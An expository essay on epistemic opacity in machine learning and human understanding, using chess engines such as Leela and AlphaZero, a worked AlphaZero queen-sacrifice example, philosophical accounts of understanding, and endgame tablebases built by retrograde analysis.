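# Epistemic opacity in machine learning and human understanding, in chess and beyond

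## What makes a learned system epistemically opaque?

A process is epistemically opaque to a person who cannot fully know how it works, even if they can see its results. The philosopher Paul Humphreys brought the term into the study of computer simulation. Philosophers now apply it mostly to machine learning, where a program's behaviour comes from adjustment to data rather than from rules somebody wrote. Such programs sort particle collisions, predict the shapes of proteins and diagnose disease, often very accurately, but the people who rely on them cannot say why a program gave a particular answer.

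Chess is a clear example of epistemic opacity. The rules fit on a page, players can test a move by playing on from it, and the best programs have long been stronger than any human. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) call these programs "silent experts" because they play at a superhuman level but give no reasons for their moves.

### Neural networks and chess engines

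A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small, similar units called neurons. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each of them by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function $\sigma$, which in many networks just replaces negative values with zero. With inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the neuron's output is

$$\sigma(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b).$$

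Neurons form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. A typical model has millions of weights and the largest have trillions, according to *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024).

A very small network is easy to understand. For example, a network can have two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and two neurons that compute $h_1 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. Its output is $y = h_1 - 2h_2$. If both inputs are 0, the output is 0. If exactly one is 1, then $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$, so the output is 1. If both are 1, then $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 1$, so the output is 0. The network computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one input is true. It has nine adjustable numbers (six weights and three biases), and a reader can say what every part contributes. The first neuron counts the inputs that are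 1, the second is active only when both are 1, and the output subtracts twice the second neuron's value from the first's.

Nobody sets the weights of a large network like this. Engineers start from random values, feed in examples with known answers, and measure the error with a formula called the loss. They then nudge every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, give the standard rule, gradient descent, which for a single weight amounts to

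$$w_i^{\text{new}} = w_i - \epsilon \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\epsilon$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. After a great many steps the engineers try the network on examples that they kept out of the training. If it does well they use it, and if it does badly they change the settings and train again. At no point does anyone decide what a particular weight is to stand for. Buijsman and Durán see here the main difference from older scientific models, in which the symbols represent physical quantities such as temperature or pressure.

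A chess engine is a program that chooses moves. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes the traditional design as a tree search combined with an evaluation function. The search explores sequences of moves and replies. The evaluation function scores each position the search reaches, usually in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), so +150 means an advantage worth about a pawn and a half. The engine also reports its principal variation, the sequence of moves it calculates as best for both sides. Programmers used to write the evaluation function by hand, but most engines now use a neural network for it.

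Players and engines alike have Elo ratings, from which one can calculate the score to expect between them. If $A$ and $B$ have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, and a draw counts as half a point, the expected score of $A$ per game is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

A lead of 200 points is therefore worth about 76 points out of 100 games.

The most important engine here is Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, an open-source program in which a large neural network guides the search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that the network outputs a policy, which is a set of probabilities over the legal moves, and a value, which is a prediction of how the game will end. The search spends more visits on moves that have a high policy probability or lead to positions with a good value, and the engine plays the move with the most visits. But the network is strong even without the search.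 In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), a version called BT4 won all five games against a human rated above 2100 using only its policy, with one pass through the network per move. Five games is a small sample, but the same paper rates BT4's policy at grandmaster level, so much of Leela's skill must be stored in the weights. An earlier network, studied in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), had 109 million weights, and the BT5 network that Bhaskar and colleagues use has 240 million.

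### Humphreys' definition

Humphreys was writing about computer simulation rather than learned systems. In the narrow sense given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science*, a simulation is a run of a program that explores, step by step, the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model. The philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss had argued that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) replied that they do, because they move humans away from the centre of how knowledge is acquired. Science now had non-human authorities that were better than any person at certain tasks, and people had to find a way to evaluate methods that go beyond their own abilities. Humphreys called this the "anthropocentric predicament" and put opacity first among the issues it raises.

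The definition runs as follows. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent $X$ at a time $t$ exactly when $X$, at $t$, fails to know every epistemically relevant element of it. If $R(P)$ stands for the relevant elements of a process $P$, then

$$P \text{ is opaque to } X \text{ at } t \iff \text{there is some } e \in R(P) \text{ that } X \text{ does not know at } t.$$

Under this definition, one unknown relevant element is enough for opacity. The definition doesn't allow for degrees, although Humphreys remarks in a footnote that readers could construct partial and full versions themselves.

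Opacity in this sense is relative to a person and a time. A club player and a Leela developer may know different things about the same engine, and the developer may know more next year. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, ties opacity to the person who is responsible for a decision and must survey the steps in time to make it. One commenter objected that this view makes refrigerators and televisions opaque too, since hardly anyone knows how they work. Schliesser answered that it depends on the circumstances. Another commenter replied that what matters is whether the relevant experts can reconstruct the causes of a failure, as they can for refrigerators. Schliesser argues that this kind of reconstruction becomes very difficult and sometimes impossible with language models.

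The definition also includes the phrase "epistemically relevant" to exclude details such as the path of each electron through a processor, which nobody needs to know to trust a sum. Humphreys' example is mathematical proof, where one reader needs a certain step as part of the justification and another finds it too trivial to mention. Humphreys adds that what counts as relevant depends on the kind of process. This gives little guidance, and most of the later argument has been about the phrase "epistemically relevant".

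Humphreys then defines a stronger condition, *essential* opacity. A process is essentially opaque to $X$ if $X$, given its nature, could not come to know all the relevant elements. Humphreys' 2004 book had used only the plain term. He means the stronger term to mark a historical break that came in the 1940s, when scientists first ran calculations based on random sampling on electronic computers. Before then, no one could automate the path from theory to application so completely that people could not inspect parts of it. A large simulation carries out more steps than any person or group could check and justify.

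Essential opacity is a property of the process, though, and people may still be able to check the answer another way. Humphreys accepts that if mathematicians found an exact solution to equations that only a computer can currently solve, the opacity would disappear. This is common in chess. An engine may search millions of positions before it reports a forced mate in four. No one will ever go through that search, but a player who has the four moves can check them by hand against every defence.

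### A network printed in full

Anyone can inspect all 240 million weights of BT5. Someone who read one weight per second without stopping would finish in a little over seven and a half years, but still could not say, for any position, why the network prefers a knight move to a pawn push.

Using the weights by hand would also take much more work than reading them. The network applies most of its weights to each of the 64 squares separately, so evaluating one position takes about ten billion multiplications, or roughly three centuries at one a second. This would yield only a list of ten billion products and the move, which the computer had already given in a fraction of a second. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar case, a computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water. Weinberg said it would produce a mountain of computer tape, with no obvious way to find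 the turbulence or the temperature in it.

So someone can have access to a system's parts without knowing what they do. In the exclusive-or network, access seems to bring that knowledge, but only because nine numbers are few enough to think about all at once.

Whether such a network is *essentially* opaque depends on which elements are taken to be relevant. If they are the weights, a patient person could inspect them all, though no one could hold them all in mind. If they are the multiplications, no one would live long enough to inspect them all. If they are larger units, such as groups of neurons that together detect a pin or a weak king, whether people can come to know them is an open empirical question.

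### Levels of a system, and secrecy

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three levels at which a system can be transparent. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the system carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in one run, on a particular machine with particular data.

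Each kind of transparency can fail by itself. Climate modellers add local repairs to keep the parts of a program working together, not for theoretical reasons, and in time the program may no longer follow the algorithm it is described as using. This is a loss of functional transparency. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model through two standard software packages and, by comparing the results, found coding errors that their field had overlooked. The algorithm was clear, but its implementation was not. Cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of telescopes carried by high-altitude balloons, causing errors that nobody could find by reading the code, because the code is correct.

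Creel also corrects Humphreys by attributing opacity to a program's size and the interactions among its steps, rather than to its speed. Humphreys describes computations as too fast for people to follow, but that is true even of a trivial sum on a modern computer, which a programmer can examine afterwards. A person could in principle trace every step of a large program and still not see how the steps combine, or how much any one of them contributed.

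Leela is fairly transparent on two of Creel's levels. Its code is public, so a programmer can find out exactly how it multiplies and searches. Its runs can also be recorded, which is sometimes necessary because an engine that uses several processor threads can choose different moves in the same position, depending on which thread finishes first. Leela lacks functional transparency. Creel notes that a learning system contains two algorithms, one that learns and one that results from the learning. Engineers wrote the learning algorithm and know it thoroughly, but nobody wrote the resulting one, and even someone who understood gradient descent perfectly could not use that knowledge to explain how a rook sacrifice came to get a high probability.

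Companies and governments also conceal how their systems work. Creel treats this as a separate problem, along with the difficulties of users who lack the training to read what they are given. The distinction matters because disclosure can remedy secrecy but not every kind of opacity. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a secret ten-line rule. The rule is opaque to the applicants by Humphreys' plain definition, since they do not know its relevant elements, but it is not essentially opaque, and publishing it would quickly remove the opacity. Leela's developers have published everything, but the chess network is still opaque. A law requiring disclosure of all such systems would make the bank's rule clear, but for a chess network it would only produce a file of 240 million numbers.

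### How the weights came to be what they are

People may also fail to understand either the finished network or the process that produced it. The philosopher Boge separates opacity about how a network learns from opacity about what it has learned. Søgaard draws a similar line between opacity of training, where experts cannot say how the data led to these weights, and opacity of inference, where they cannot say why this input leads to that output. The two distinctions have slightly different purposes. Boge asks which patterns in the data the network has picked up, which is what a scientist wants to know, while Søgaard's distinction is closer to a test for an expert who has the network in front of them.

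A system's training can be clear while its workings are opaque, or the other way round. A simple spam filter may store how often each word occurred in junk mail. Anyone can recompute these numbers by counting, so the training is clear, but with a million words no one can survey how they combine into a verdict on a very long message. By contrast, a reader can understand the exclusive-or network completely without knowing how gradient descent reached its nine numbers from a random start.

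Stein and Raidl focus on the learning process, which they think philosophers have neglected. They treat training as a complex dynamical system, like the weather or an ecosystem, and look for the features that make such systems hard to understand.

One source of opacity is sensitivity to the starting point. Stein and Raidl use a textbook example, the formula $x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1 - x_n)$. Started at 0.51, it gives about 0.53 after ten steps, and started at 0.52 it gives about 0.996. Neural networks show something comparable. In experiments that Stein and Raidl cite, changing one parameter of the distribution from which engineers draw the initial weights decided whether a network learned its task or failed to converge. In others, the choice of distribution shifted the test error by up to 12 percentage points. Stein and Raidl admit that whether this is "sensitivity" depends on what one counts as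 a small change. The experiments changed the distribution itself, which is a good deal coarser than changing a starting value from 0.51 to 0.52.

The update rule itself creates feedback between weights. The slope for one weight depends on the current values of potentially all the others, and changing that weight changes their slopes too. Training therefore can't be reduced to short causal stories of the form "this example set that weight." The result also depends on the data and their order, sometimes strongly. In one experiment, a change to a single training image, invisible to the eye, flipped the network's answers on 16 of 30 test images.

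The comparison with the weather breaks down here. Meteorologists cannot measure the atmosphere exactly, whereas machine-learning researchers have the code, the data, the settings and the starting weights, and can rerun the training and watch. Yet they cannot predict, even roughly, what a change will do before they run it. Stein and Raidl take this as evidence that the difficulty lies in the structure of learning rather than in limited access, and they conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible. The first claim seems right, but the second has weaker support, because "hard to anticipate with present theory" falls well short of Humphreys' "impossible given the nature of the agent". Even if training stayed opaque forever, the finished network might not, just as one can follow a proof without knowing how its author found it.

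The difficulty is probably worse for Leela than their analysis suggests, because they consider only supervised learning, where people supply the examples. Leela's training games come from self-play, in which a Leela network guides the choice of moves, so the weights help produce the data that later shape them.

### Does the definition capture the complaint?

In two works, the philosopher Claus Beisbart has asked whether Humphreys' definition of epistemic opacity matches what scientists are complaining about when they call a system a black box.

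Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, begins with the wording of the definition that a process is opaque if people cannot know all its relevant elements. To "know an element" might mean knowing that it exists, what it does, what its inputs and outputs were, or that it gave the correct result. The phrase "relevant elements" raises a dilemma. If the process is divided into large pieces, they are plainly relevant, but people can know them, so the process is not opaque. If it is divided into tiny pieces, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each is relevant. Chess networks fit this dilemma rather well. One large element is that the network receives a position and returns probabilities, which everyone knows. But engineers routinely round every weight to fewer digits to make a network run faster, and it plays about as well as before, so it is hard to maintain that the exact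 value of any single weight is relevant.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed calling a process opaque when people cannot survey all the steps that justify its result. Beisbart takes this to mean that people cannot check the computation by hand, and objects that the definition merely renames the familiar problem of verifying software, for which programmers have tests.

Another response is that transparency depends on whether a model is intelligible to the people who use it, not on its computation. In 1950 the economist Bill Phillips published an account of a machine that represented a national economy by water running through tubes and valves. The machine was transparent because its users could see what each part stood for, and the number of steps had little to do with it. On this view, a network may be clear enough for one purpose and far too opaque for another, and there is no overall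 fact about how transparent it is. This fits the way people talk, and it explains why rounding the weights does not matter. But the view risks a problem that Beisbart points out in discussing relevance. If the agent's interests decide which elements count, a process stops being opaque to anyone who does not care how it works, such as a gambler who only wants the winning move.

Beisbart's proposal avoids this by fixing the question before asking about the person. On this proposal, a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition applies the same question to the gambler and the grandmaster, makes opacity a matter of degree, and counts understanding as well as knowledge.

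The proposal also brings out a difference between simulations and networks. When a climate model yields a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres, one could try to explain the figure at three levels: the physics of the hardware, the billions of calculations, or the model's equations and starting state. The first two are hopeless, but the third is feasible because scientists wrote the equations and know what the symbols mean. A chess network also has hardware and calculations, but so far there is very little to explain its output at the third level. Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, reaches a similar conclusion by starting from what working scientists say, for instance that they struggle to predict what a model will output. Beisbart treats their complaints as symptoms and Humphreys' opacity as a proposed diagnosis, and concludes that the diagnosis holds for some forms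 of machine learning but gives only part of the cause. Another part is that researchers lack informative higher-level descriptions of their models.

"Opacity" can cover all these difficulties or name just one of them. The broader sense is closer to ordinary speech, but it can't explain why scientists fail to understand a network, because calling the network opaque would only repeat that they don't understand it. Humphreys' narrower sense has the advantage that one can ask whether a person who escaped opacity would understand. Beisbart asks this about an imaginary super-scientist, Susan, who knows every calculation in a simulation and has checked each one. If Susan studied Leela instead, she could recite all ten billion products behind the move and confirm that they are correct. But to tell whether the move would still be best with the black king one square to the left, she would have to do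 the multiplications again for the new position.

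## How does knowing why a move is good differ from knowing that it is?

Susan, the imaginary scientist who has checked every multiplication behind one of Leela's moves, may well know that the move is good, but she cannot say why. She lacks what philosophers call understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers neglected understanding for a long time, and Carl Hempel played it down in the philosophy of science. In 2003, Jonathan Kvanvig argued that understanding, unlike knowledge, is worth more than the truth and justification that go into it.

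The usual examples in this literature are house fires, eclipses and spilled coffee. A chess move works just as well, and anyone can set up the position.

### The pawn on h6

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, found the move. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) gave the position to a grandmaster as a puzzle. Players name each square by its column, lettered a to h from White's left, and its row, numbered from White's side. Black has knights on d4 and f6, a pawn on e5 defending the d4 knight, and a bishop on g7, diagonally behind the f6 knight. White is about to make its ninth move and has a knight on f3, a pawn on h3 and a bishop to bring into play.

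The grandmaster moved the bishop to e3 (written 9.Be3), a natural move that brings out a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero instead plays 9.Bg5. Black attacks the bishop with a pawn, 9...h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. Each side has used one extra move, so the position is the same as after the grandmaster's move, with Black to move, except that a black pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

Play may continue 10...O-O (Black castles, which puts the king on g8) 11.Nxd4 exd4 12.Qxd4. White's queen has won a pawn but stands on the same diagonal as the bishop on g7, with only the knight on f6 between them. Black moves the knight with 12...Ng4, so the bishop now attacks the queen. White gives up the queen with 13.hxg4 Bxd4 14.Bxd4, receiving a knight, a bishop and a pawn in return. On the usual scale these are worth seven points and a queen is worth nine, yet White is better. According to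 Schut and colleagues, the same sacrifice loses if Black's h-pawn is on h7.

The final position suggests why it matters so much whether Black's pawn is on h6 or h7. A king on g8 defends a pawn on h7 but not one on h6. White's h-pawn has captured on g4, so a white rook on the h-file would attack h6. White's bishop on d4 has a clear diagonal to g7 and h8, two squares beside the king. A rook that took on h6 would therefore threaten checkmate on h8, where the bishop would protect it. If the rook took a pawn on h7 instead, the king would take the rook.

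*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on the chess site Lichess, agrees about the two pawn positions and adds a second reason for the bishop's detour. If White plays 9.Be3 at once, Black can exchange knights on f3, put the other knight on h5 and push the f-pawn, with a good game. That push is weaker once the h-pawn is on h6.

### Three pupils

Suppose a reliable coach tells Nina that 9.Bg5 is the best move and says no more. Nina now knows that it is best. She can play it, recommend it and win a bet on it. The coach tells Omar the same and adds "because the pawn on h6 makes a queen sacrifice work". Omar can repeat this but has no idea how a pawn could have that effect. Ruth has gone through the moves on a board and sees how the pawn, the file and the diagonal together make the sacrifice work.

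The philosopher Alison Hills describes understanding why as a set of abilities, and only Ruth has them. Let $q$ be the reason why $p$. Someone who understands why $p$ can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can infer $p$ from $q$ and, if told only that $p$, can come up with $q$. They can also do this for a similar pair, $q'$ and $p'$, that nobody has explained to them. In the example, $p$ is that White can safely give up the queen, and $q$ is that the pawn stands on h6 with the file and the diagonal open. Ruth will not sacrifice the queen if the pawn is on h7. In another game, with different pieces on the board, she may notice that it would help to lure a pawn away from its king before attacking. *Explanation, understanding, and control* (Smith, 2014) defends a similar view, that a person who understands why must be able to use the explanation to form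 sensible intentions across a range of conceivable conditions.

Omar is like the child in an example from Duncan Pritchard. A house has burned down, and a parent tells the child that faulty wiring caused the fire. Pritchard allows that the child knows, in a thin sense, why the house burned down, but denies that the child understands why, since the child has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. In the fuller sense of "knowing why", which requires such understanding, Omar doesn't know why the move is good either.

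### Luck, truth and skill

Philosophers disagree about whether Ruth has a special kind of knowledge or something else. In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm describes a view, dating back at least to Aristotle, that people move from knowing that something is so to understanding why when they learn its cause. Omar seems to be a counterexample. Defenders can answer that he has only learned that a certain sentence is true, and that knowing a cause properly includes knowing how it makes a difference.

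Luck raises a harder problem. Suppose Ruth took the analysis from a sound book on a shelf where all the other books contained invented analysis. Many philosophers would say that she does not know that the sacrifice works, because she could easily have picked up a different book. Kvanvig held that understanding can survive this kind of luck, since it depends on how a person's beliefs fit together and not on where they came from. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, replied that luck can undermine understanding just as it undermines knowledge. On Pritchard's view, Ruth understands if her own book is sound and only the books around it are bad, but not if its author made up the line and happened to be right. *Folk Attributions of Understanding* (2018) tested ordinary people's judgments and found that luck had little effect, and that the effect was about the same for knowing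 why and understanding why, which counts against Kvanvig's contrast between knowledge and understanding.

The dispute is less pressing in chess than for house fires, because Ruth can play the moves out and look for a better defence. Once she has done that, it hardly matters which book she started from.

Elgin, in *Understanding and The Facts*, thinks it is too demanding to require that an explanation be true, because science explains a great deal with idealisations that are strictly false. Chess players also use a idealisation when they value a queen at nine pawns, and this scale goes wrong in the position that AlphaZero was aiming for. Still, a beginner who uses the scale understands most exchanges better than one who doesn't. But if Ruth believed that 9.Bg5 works because it wins a rook, we would not say that she understood the move, however useful the belief was to her. Kvanvig compromises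 by allowing falsehoods at the edges of an explanation but not at its centre. This fits the chess case well, since Ruth can understand the move if she is wrong about what a queen is worth, but not if she is wrong about the pawn.

Henk de Regt argues that understanding depends on skill. In his view, scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory they can work with, and one sign of this is that they can see roughly what will follow without doing the exact calculation. Critics reply that any such skill is already part of knowing a good explanation. Whoever is right, de Regt's sign distinguishes Ruth from Susan. Both could find out what happens with the pawn on h7, but only Ruth could tell roughly what would happen without calculating it exactly.

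### Why telling is not enough

Nina's knowledge came entirely from the coach, and people get most of what they know from others in this way. The coach could also have told her the reason, but that would only have put her in Omar's position. John Greco raises the puzzle of why testimony can't pass on understanding if understanding is a kind of knowledge and testimony can pass on knowledge.

The best answer is that Ruth has a set of abilities that Omar lacks. A hearer can take over a belief and its justification on the speaker's authority, but can't acquire an ability that way. Hills (2019), in *Moral testimony*, distinguishes two ways of teaching. In transmission, pupils take someone's word for something and gain second-hand knowledge. In propagation, they gain first-hand knowledge, which they hold for reasons of their own. A coach uses propagation when they make Ruth play through the sacrifice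 twice, once with each pawn position.

Philosophers disagree about whether testimony can transmit understanding. Tanigawa (2025), in *Can Understanding Be Transmitted by Testimony?*, defends the pessimistic view against several recent objections. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when the hearer cooperates with the speaker instead of merely deferring. The disagreement is partly about what counts as "testimony", since both sides can agree that the hearer has to do some of the thinking.

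An engine gives a move, a numerical evaluation and a principal variation, which puts its user roughly where Nina is. But instead of just deferring to the engine, users can put the pawn back on h7 and run it again, or play their own choice and see how the engine refutes it. Schut and colleagues suggest that this kind of exchange could improve on their own teaching method, in which grandmasters only studied AlphaZero's lines.

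### How to test for it

A teacher has to infer from what a pupil does whether they are more like Ruth or Omar. The pupil's confidence is a poor guide, because a line often seems obvious once an engine has shown it.

The obvious test is to set new positions in which the same idea works. Schut and colleagues tested their grandmasters this way, and Nina would fail unless she got lucky. Luck is a real worry when there are few positions. A pupil who picks at random among three plausible moves in each of four positions has about a 41 percent chance of getting at least two right. Pupils may also do better simply because they have learned to expect strange moves, as Schut and colleagues concede. The test can also fail people who do understand. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* argues that strong players often know an idea and see it in the position, but reject the move because they miss something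 when calculating several moves ahead.

"What if" questions test understanding more thoroughly. For example, does the sacrifice still work with the pawn on h7, and what if Black ignores the bishop on g5? Omar can't answer either question. But Susan could answer the first by redoing the whole calculation, and an engine can answer any number of such questions, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the pupil used the reason for the move to reach it. A time limit helps a little by leaving less time to recalculate.

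It also matters which questions the teacher asks. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, use noughts and crosses to show how a bad strategy can look sound. The second player wins if possible, otherwise blocks, and otherwise takes the centre, a corner or a side, in that order. This strategy draws against an opponent who starts in the centre. But if the opponent starts in a corner, and takes the opposite corner after the player takes the centre, the player must take a third corner under these rules. The opponent then takes the fourth, blocking the player's line and threatening to win in two places at once. A teacher who started only in the centre would not discover that the strategy can lose this way.

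The remaining test is to ask for an explanation. Omar may pass it, at least until someone asks a follow-up question. Cui and colleagues warn that a plausible description of a strategy can leave out the details that matter. A player who picks excellent moves at a glance in a five-minute game, but can say afterwards only that they "looked right", may fail the test. On Hills' account, such a player lacks one of the abilities that make up understanding but may have most of the others. This player still seems to understand the position better than Nina does.

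Viswanathan Anand, five times world champion, described something like this in a 2026 interview that Cui and colleagues quote. He said that people can no longer argue with chess engines. They can still disagree, but have "lost the ability to explain why". This is one player's impression, and it allows two readings. The player may have a sound feel for the position but be unable to put it into words, or may be relying on an old habit of judgment that the engine would refute in a few moves. Asking for reasons cannot show which is true, since the player has none to give in either case, but playing on from the position might.

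### Do the best players understand how to win?

Kahn (2023) argues in *Chess and Antirealism* that because the best human players cannot beat the best programs, we have good reason to think these players do not understand how to make winning moves. Since the universe is much more complex than chess, Kahn argues, we also have good reason to think that the best human theories about unobservable things, such as protons, are wrong.

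Kahn calls a move winning if it starts a sequence that leads with growing inevitability towards a win, even if it does not force one. The main evidence that a move is winning is how games turn out. Kahn argues that human insight and machine calculation must lead to different moves, because otherwise people would at least draw against machines. People cannot carry out the machine's calculations, and with AlphaZero they do not even know how it scores a position. Kahn concludes that people cannot explain why the engine moves as it does and, since the engine's moves win, that they cannot explain winning moves.

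The last step does not follow, because why an engine chose a move is a different question from why the move is good. No one can survey the computation that led AlphaZero to 9.Bg5, but Ruth can explain why the move is good. Kahn's own standard supports this distinction. According to *Chess and Antirealism*, understanding a winning move means being able to explain how it confers an advantage in pieces, strategy or position, and none of this is visible in the arithmetic. So people's inability to follow the arithmetic does not show that they lack the explanation.

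Losing to an engine is weak evidence that a player doesn't understand the game. Suppose a grandmaster finds and fully understands the right move in 95 percent of positions, and a single mistake is enough to lose. The chance of playing 40 moves without a mistake is $0.95^{40}$, or about 13 percent, so the grandmaster would lose about 87 percent of such games despite understanding nearly every move.

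Kahn considers some objections. One is that computers multiply far better than people, yet no one concludes that people do not understand multiplication. Kahn replies that being able in principle to perform each step is not the same as understanding the whole, and that AlphaZero makes the comparison moot. Another is that people solve endgame puzzles and regularly beat each other. Kahn answers with a story set in 1972, before strong engines existed. A grandmaster watches two ordinary ten-year-olds play and concludes that neither understands how to make winning moves, even though one usually wins. Grandmasters are now in the children's position relative to engines.

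A ten-year-old who checkmates a king trapped behind its own pawns, and can explain why the king has no escape, understands that winning move, even if the child does not understand most others.

The problem with Kahn's inference is especially clear in Go. Kahn notes in a footnote that in 2023 people found a way to beat top programs by distracting them while encircling their stones, and he accepts that the argument therefore cannot start from Go. But the trick exploited a fault in the programs and would probably not have worked on an equally skilled human. If losing to programs had shown that Go players did not understand their game, it is hard to see how discovering this trick could have restored their understanding.

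Engines have still shown something more modest, that there are many good moves no human can explain. The inference from this to physics is even weaker, because a universe with vastly more parts than a chess game may follow laws that are easier to find than the best move in a difficult middlegame. Kahn presents the argument as one consideration among many, not as decisive.

### More and less understanding

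If grandmasters understand a good deal of chess but not all of it, understanding must come in degrees. Even a single move can be understood to different degrees. A player may see only that 9.Bg5 provokes a pawn move, or also that the pawn move makes the sacrifice work, or also how the file and the diagonal combine against the king. The same is true of whole openings. In the interview excerpts that Lichess published, Anand estimates that a player who follows the engine's suggestions in an unfamiliar opening is "60% of the way" there, but probably lacks many of the details and finesses.

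Expressing understanding as a percentage implies a single scale, and there probably isn't one. One player may be able to say what changes when any piece moves but explain it badly, while another explains well but gets half the variations wrong. It isn't clear that either understands more than the other.

A person can also understand one move fully without understanding what it shares with others of its kind. Schut and colleagues took 9.Bg5 from a group of positions that AlphaZero's network represents similarly. In another position from the group, White plays a quiet queen move, 21.Qd2, and later gives up a pawn by pushing it to b4, although this loosens the cover around White's own king. Schut and colleagues suggest that both plans use the opponent's weaknesses to improve White's pieces, but admit that it is not clear exactly what the positions share. Ruth could explain every move of the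 queen sacrifice and still not know why 21.Qd2 belongs in the same group.

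## Can perfect endgame databases leave experts without understanding?

It isn't clear what 21.Qd2 has in common with 9.Bg5. Nobody can read the weights of AlphaZero's network, but that may not be the only reason, because players have similar trouble with endgame tablebases, which have no weights. A tablebase is a database of the exact result and the best move for every position with a certain small set of pieces. Programmers have built tablebases for every ending with up to seven pieces, including kings. They contain nothing learned, the method of building them can be described in a paragraph, and every answer is provably correct.

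### Working backwards from checkmate

The method is called retrograde analysis. The computer scientist Ken Thompson used it in the 1970s to solve king and queen against king and rook. *How God plays chess* (Friedel, 2018) retells his explanation. The program lists every legal position with these four pieces, about 1.9 million, and marks each checkmate with a 0. It then takes back one move from every checkmate and marks the resulting positions with a 1, since the player to move can give mate at once. Next it finds the positions where every legal move leads to a 1 and marks them with a 2, since the player to move can't escape mate. It repeats these two steps, getting one move further from mate each time, until it finds nothing new to mark.

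For example, if White has a king on c6 and a queen on b7, and Black has only a king, on b8, Black is checkmated, so the position gets a 0. With the queen back on h7 and White to move, the position gets a 1. If Black's king is on d8 instead, the queen can mate on d7, so that position also gets a 1. If Black's king is on c8 and it is Black's move, the king can go only to b8 or d8. Both moves lead to positions with a 1, so this position gets a 2. With White's king back on c5 and White to move, the position gets a 3, and the winning move is king to c6.

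More formally, let $W_n$ be the set of positions with White to move in which White can force mate within $n$ moves, and let $W_0$ be empty. Then a position belongs to $W_{n+1}$ exactly when White has a move that either

- gives checkmate, or
- leaves Black with at least one legal reply, every one of which leads into $W_n$.

The program stops when $W_{n+1} = W_n$. Every position in the final set is a win for White, because the marks lead step by step to mate. White cannot force mate from any position outside the set, because every White move either stalemates Black, which is a draw, or allows a reply that leads to another position outside the set.

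Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so programmers have to solve the small endings first. Thompson's four-piece ending took half a day on a mainframe. Each extra piece multiplies the work many times over, and the seven-piece tablebases cover about 420 trillion positions. Lichess' *Op1* announced a partial set for eight pieces in 2025. It covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn block each other's way to promotion. These are only 1.3 percent of all eight-piece positions but about half of those in real games.

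### Endings that the textbooks had wrong

Tablebases soon overturned some old verdicts. For more than three centuries, chess writers held that a queen could not generally beat two bishops. Stiller (1996), in *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*, traces this opinion to 1634 and reports that Thompson's program refuted it with a 71-move win. In 1851, Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz argued that a knight could hold out against two bishops, but Thompson's program showed that the bishops generally win.

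Stiller extended the method to endings with six pieces, including rook and bishop against two knights, which the endgame specialist John Roycroft had called "known to be a draw" in 1972. Stiller's program found that the side with the rook wins in 96 percent of positions when it has the move, though the win can take 223 moves. The percentage somewhat overstates the advantage, because in a random position the player to move can often capture a piece immediately. Stiller still classes the ending as a general win. The Latvian analyst Friedrich Amelung had reached the same conclusion in the early 1900s, but the world champion Max Euwe later disagreed.

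The longest win Stiller found was with rook and knight against two knights, where White needs 243 moves before it can safely capture a piece. A later calculation counted 262 moves to checkmate. The Dutch writer Tim Krabbé published the moves and remarked that grandmasters have no advantage in such endings over "someone who had learned chess yesterday".

The records have since grown. ChessBase (2022) reports a seven-piece position in which mate takes 549 moves. In eight-piece endings without pawns, the longest win that the physicist Marc Bourzutschky found takes 584 moves, though many people had expected the eight-piece record to pass 1,000. The totals depend on where one stops counting, since a player usually cares about reaching an easily won ending, not the exact number of moves to mate.

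| Pieces | Moves to a winning capture, promotion or mate | Moves to mate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 115 | 115 |
| 6 | 243 | 262 |
| 7 | 517 | 549 |
| 8 (endings without pawns) | 584 | not known |

### Masters against the tablebase

Wins this long hardly matter in competition, because a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Queen against rook is a fairer test of human players. The longest win takes 31 moves with perfect play, well within the limit, and most strong players thought the ending was easy.

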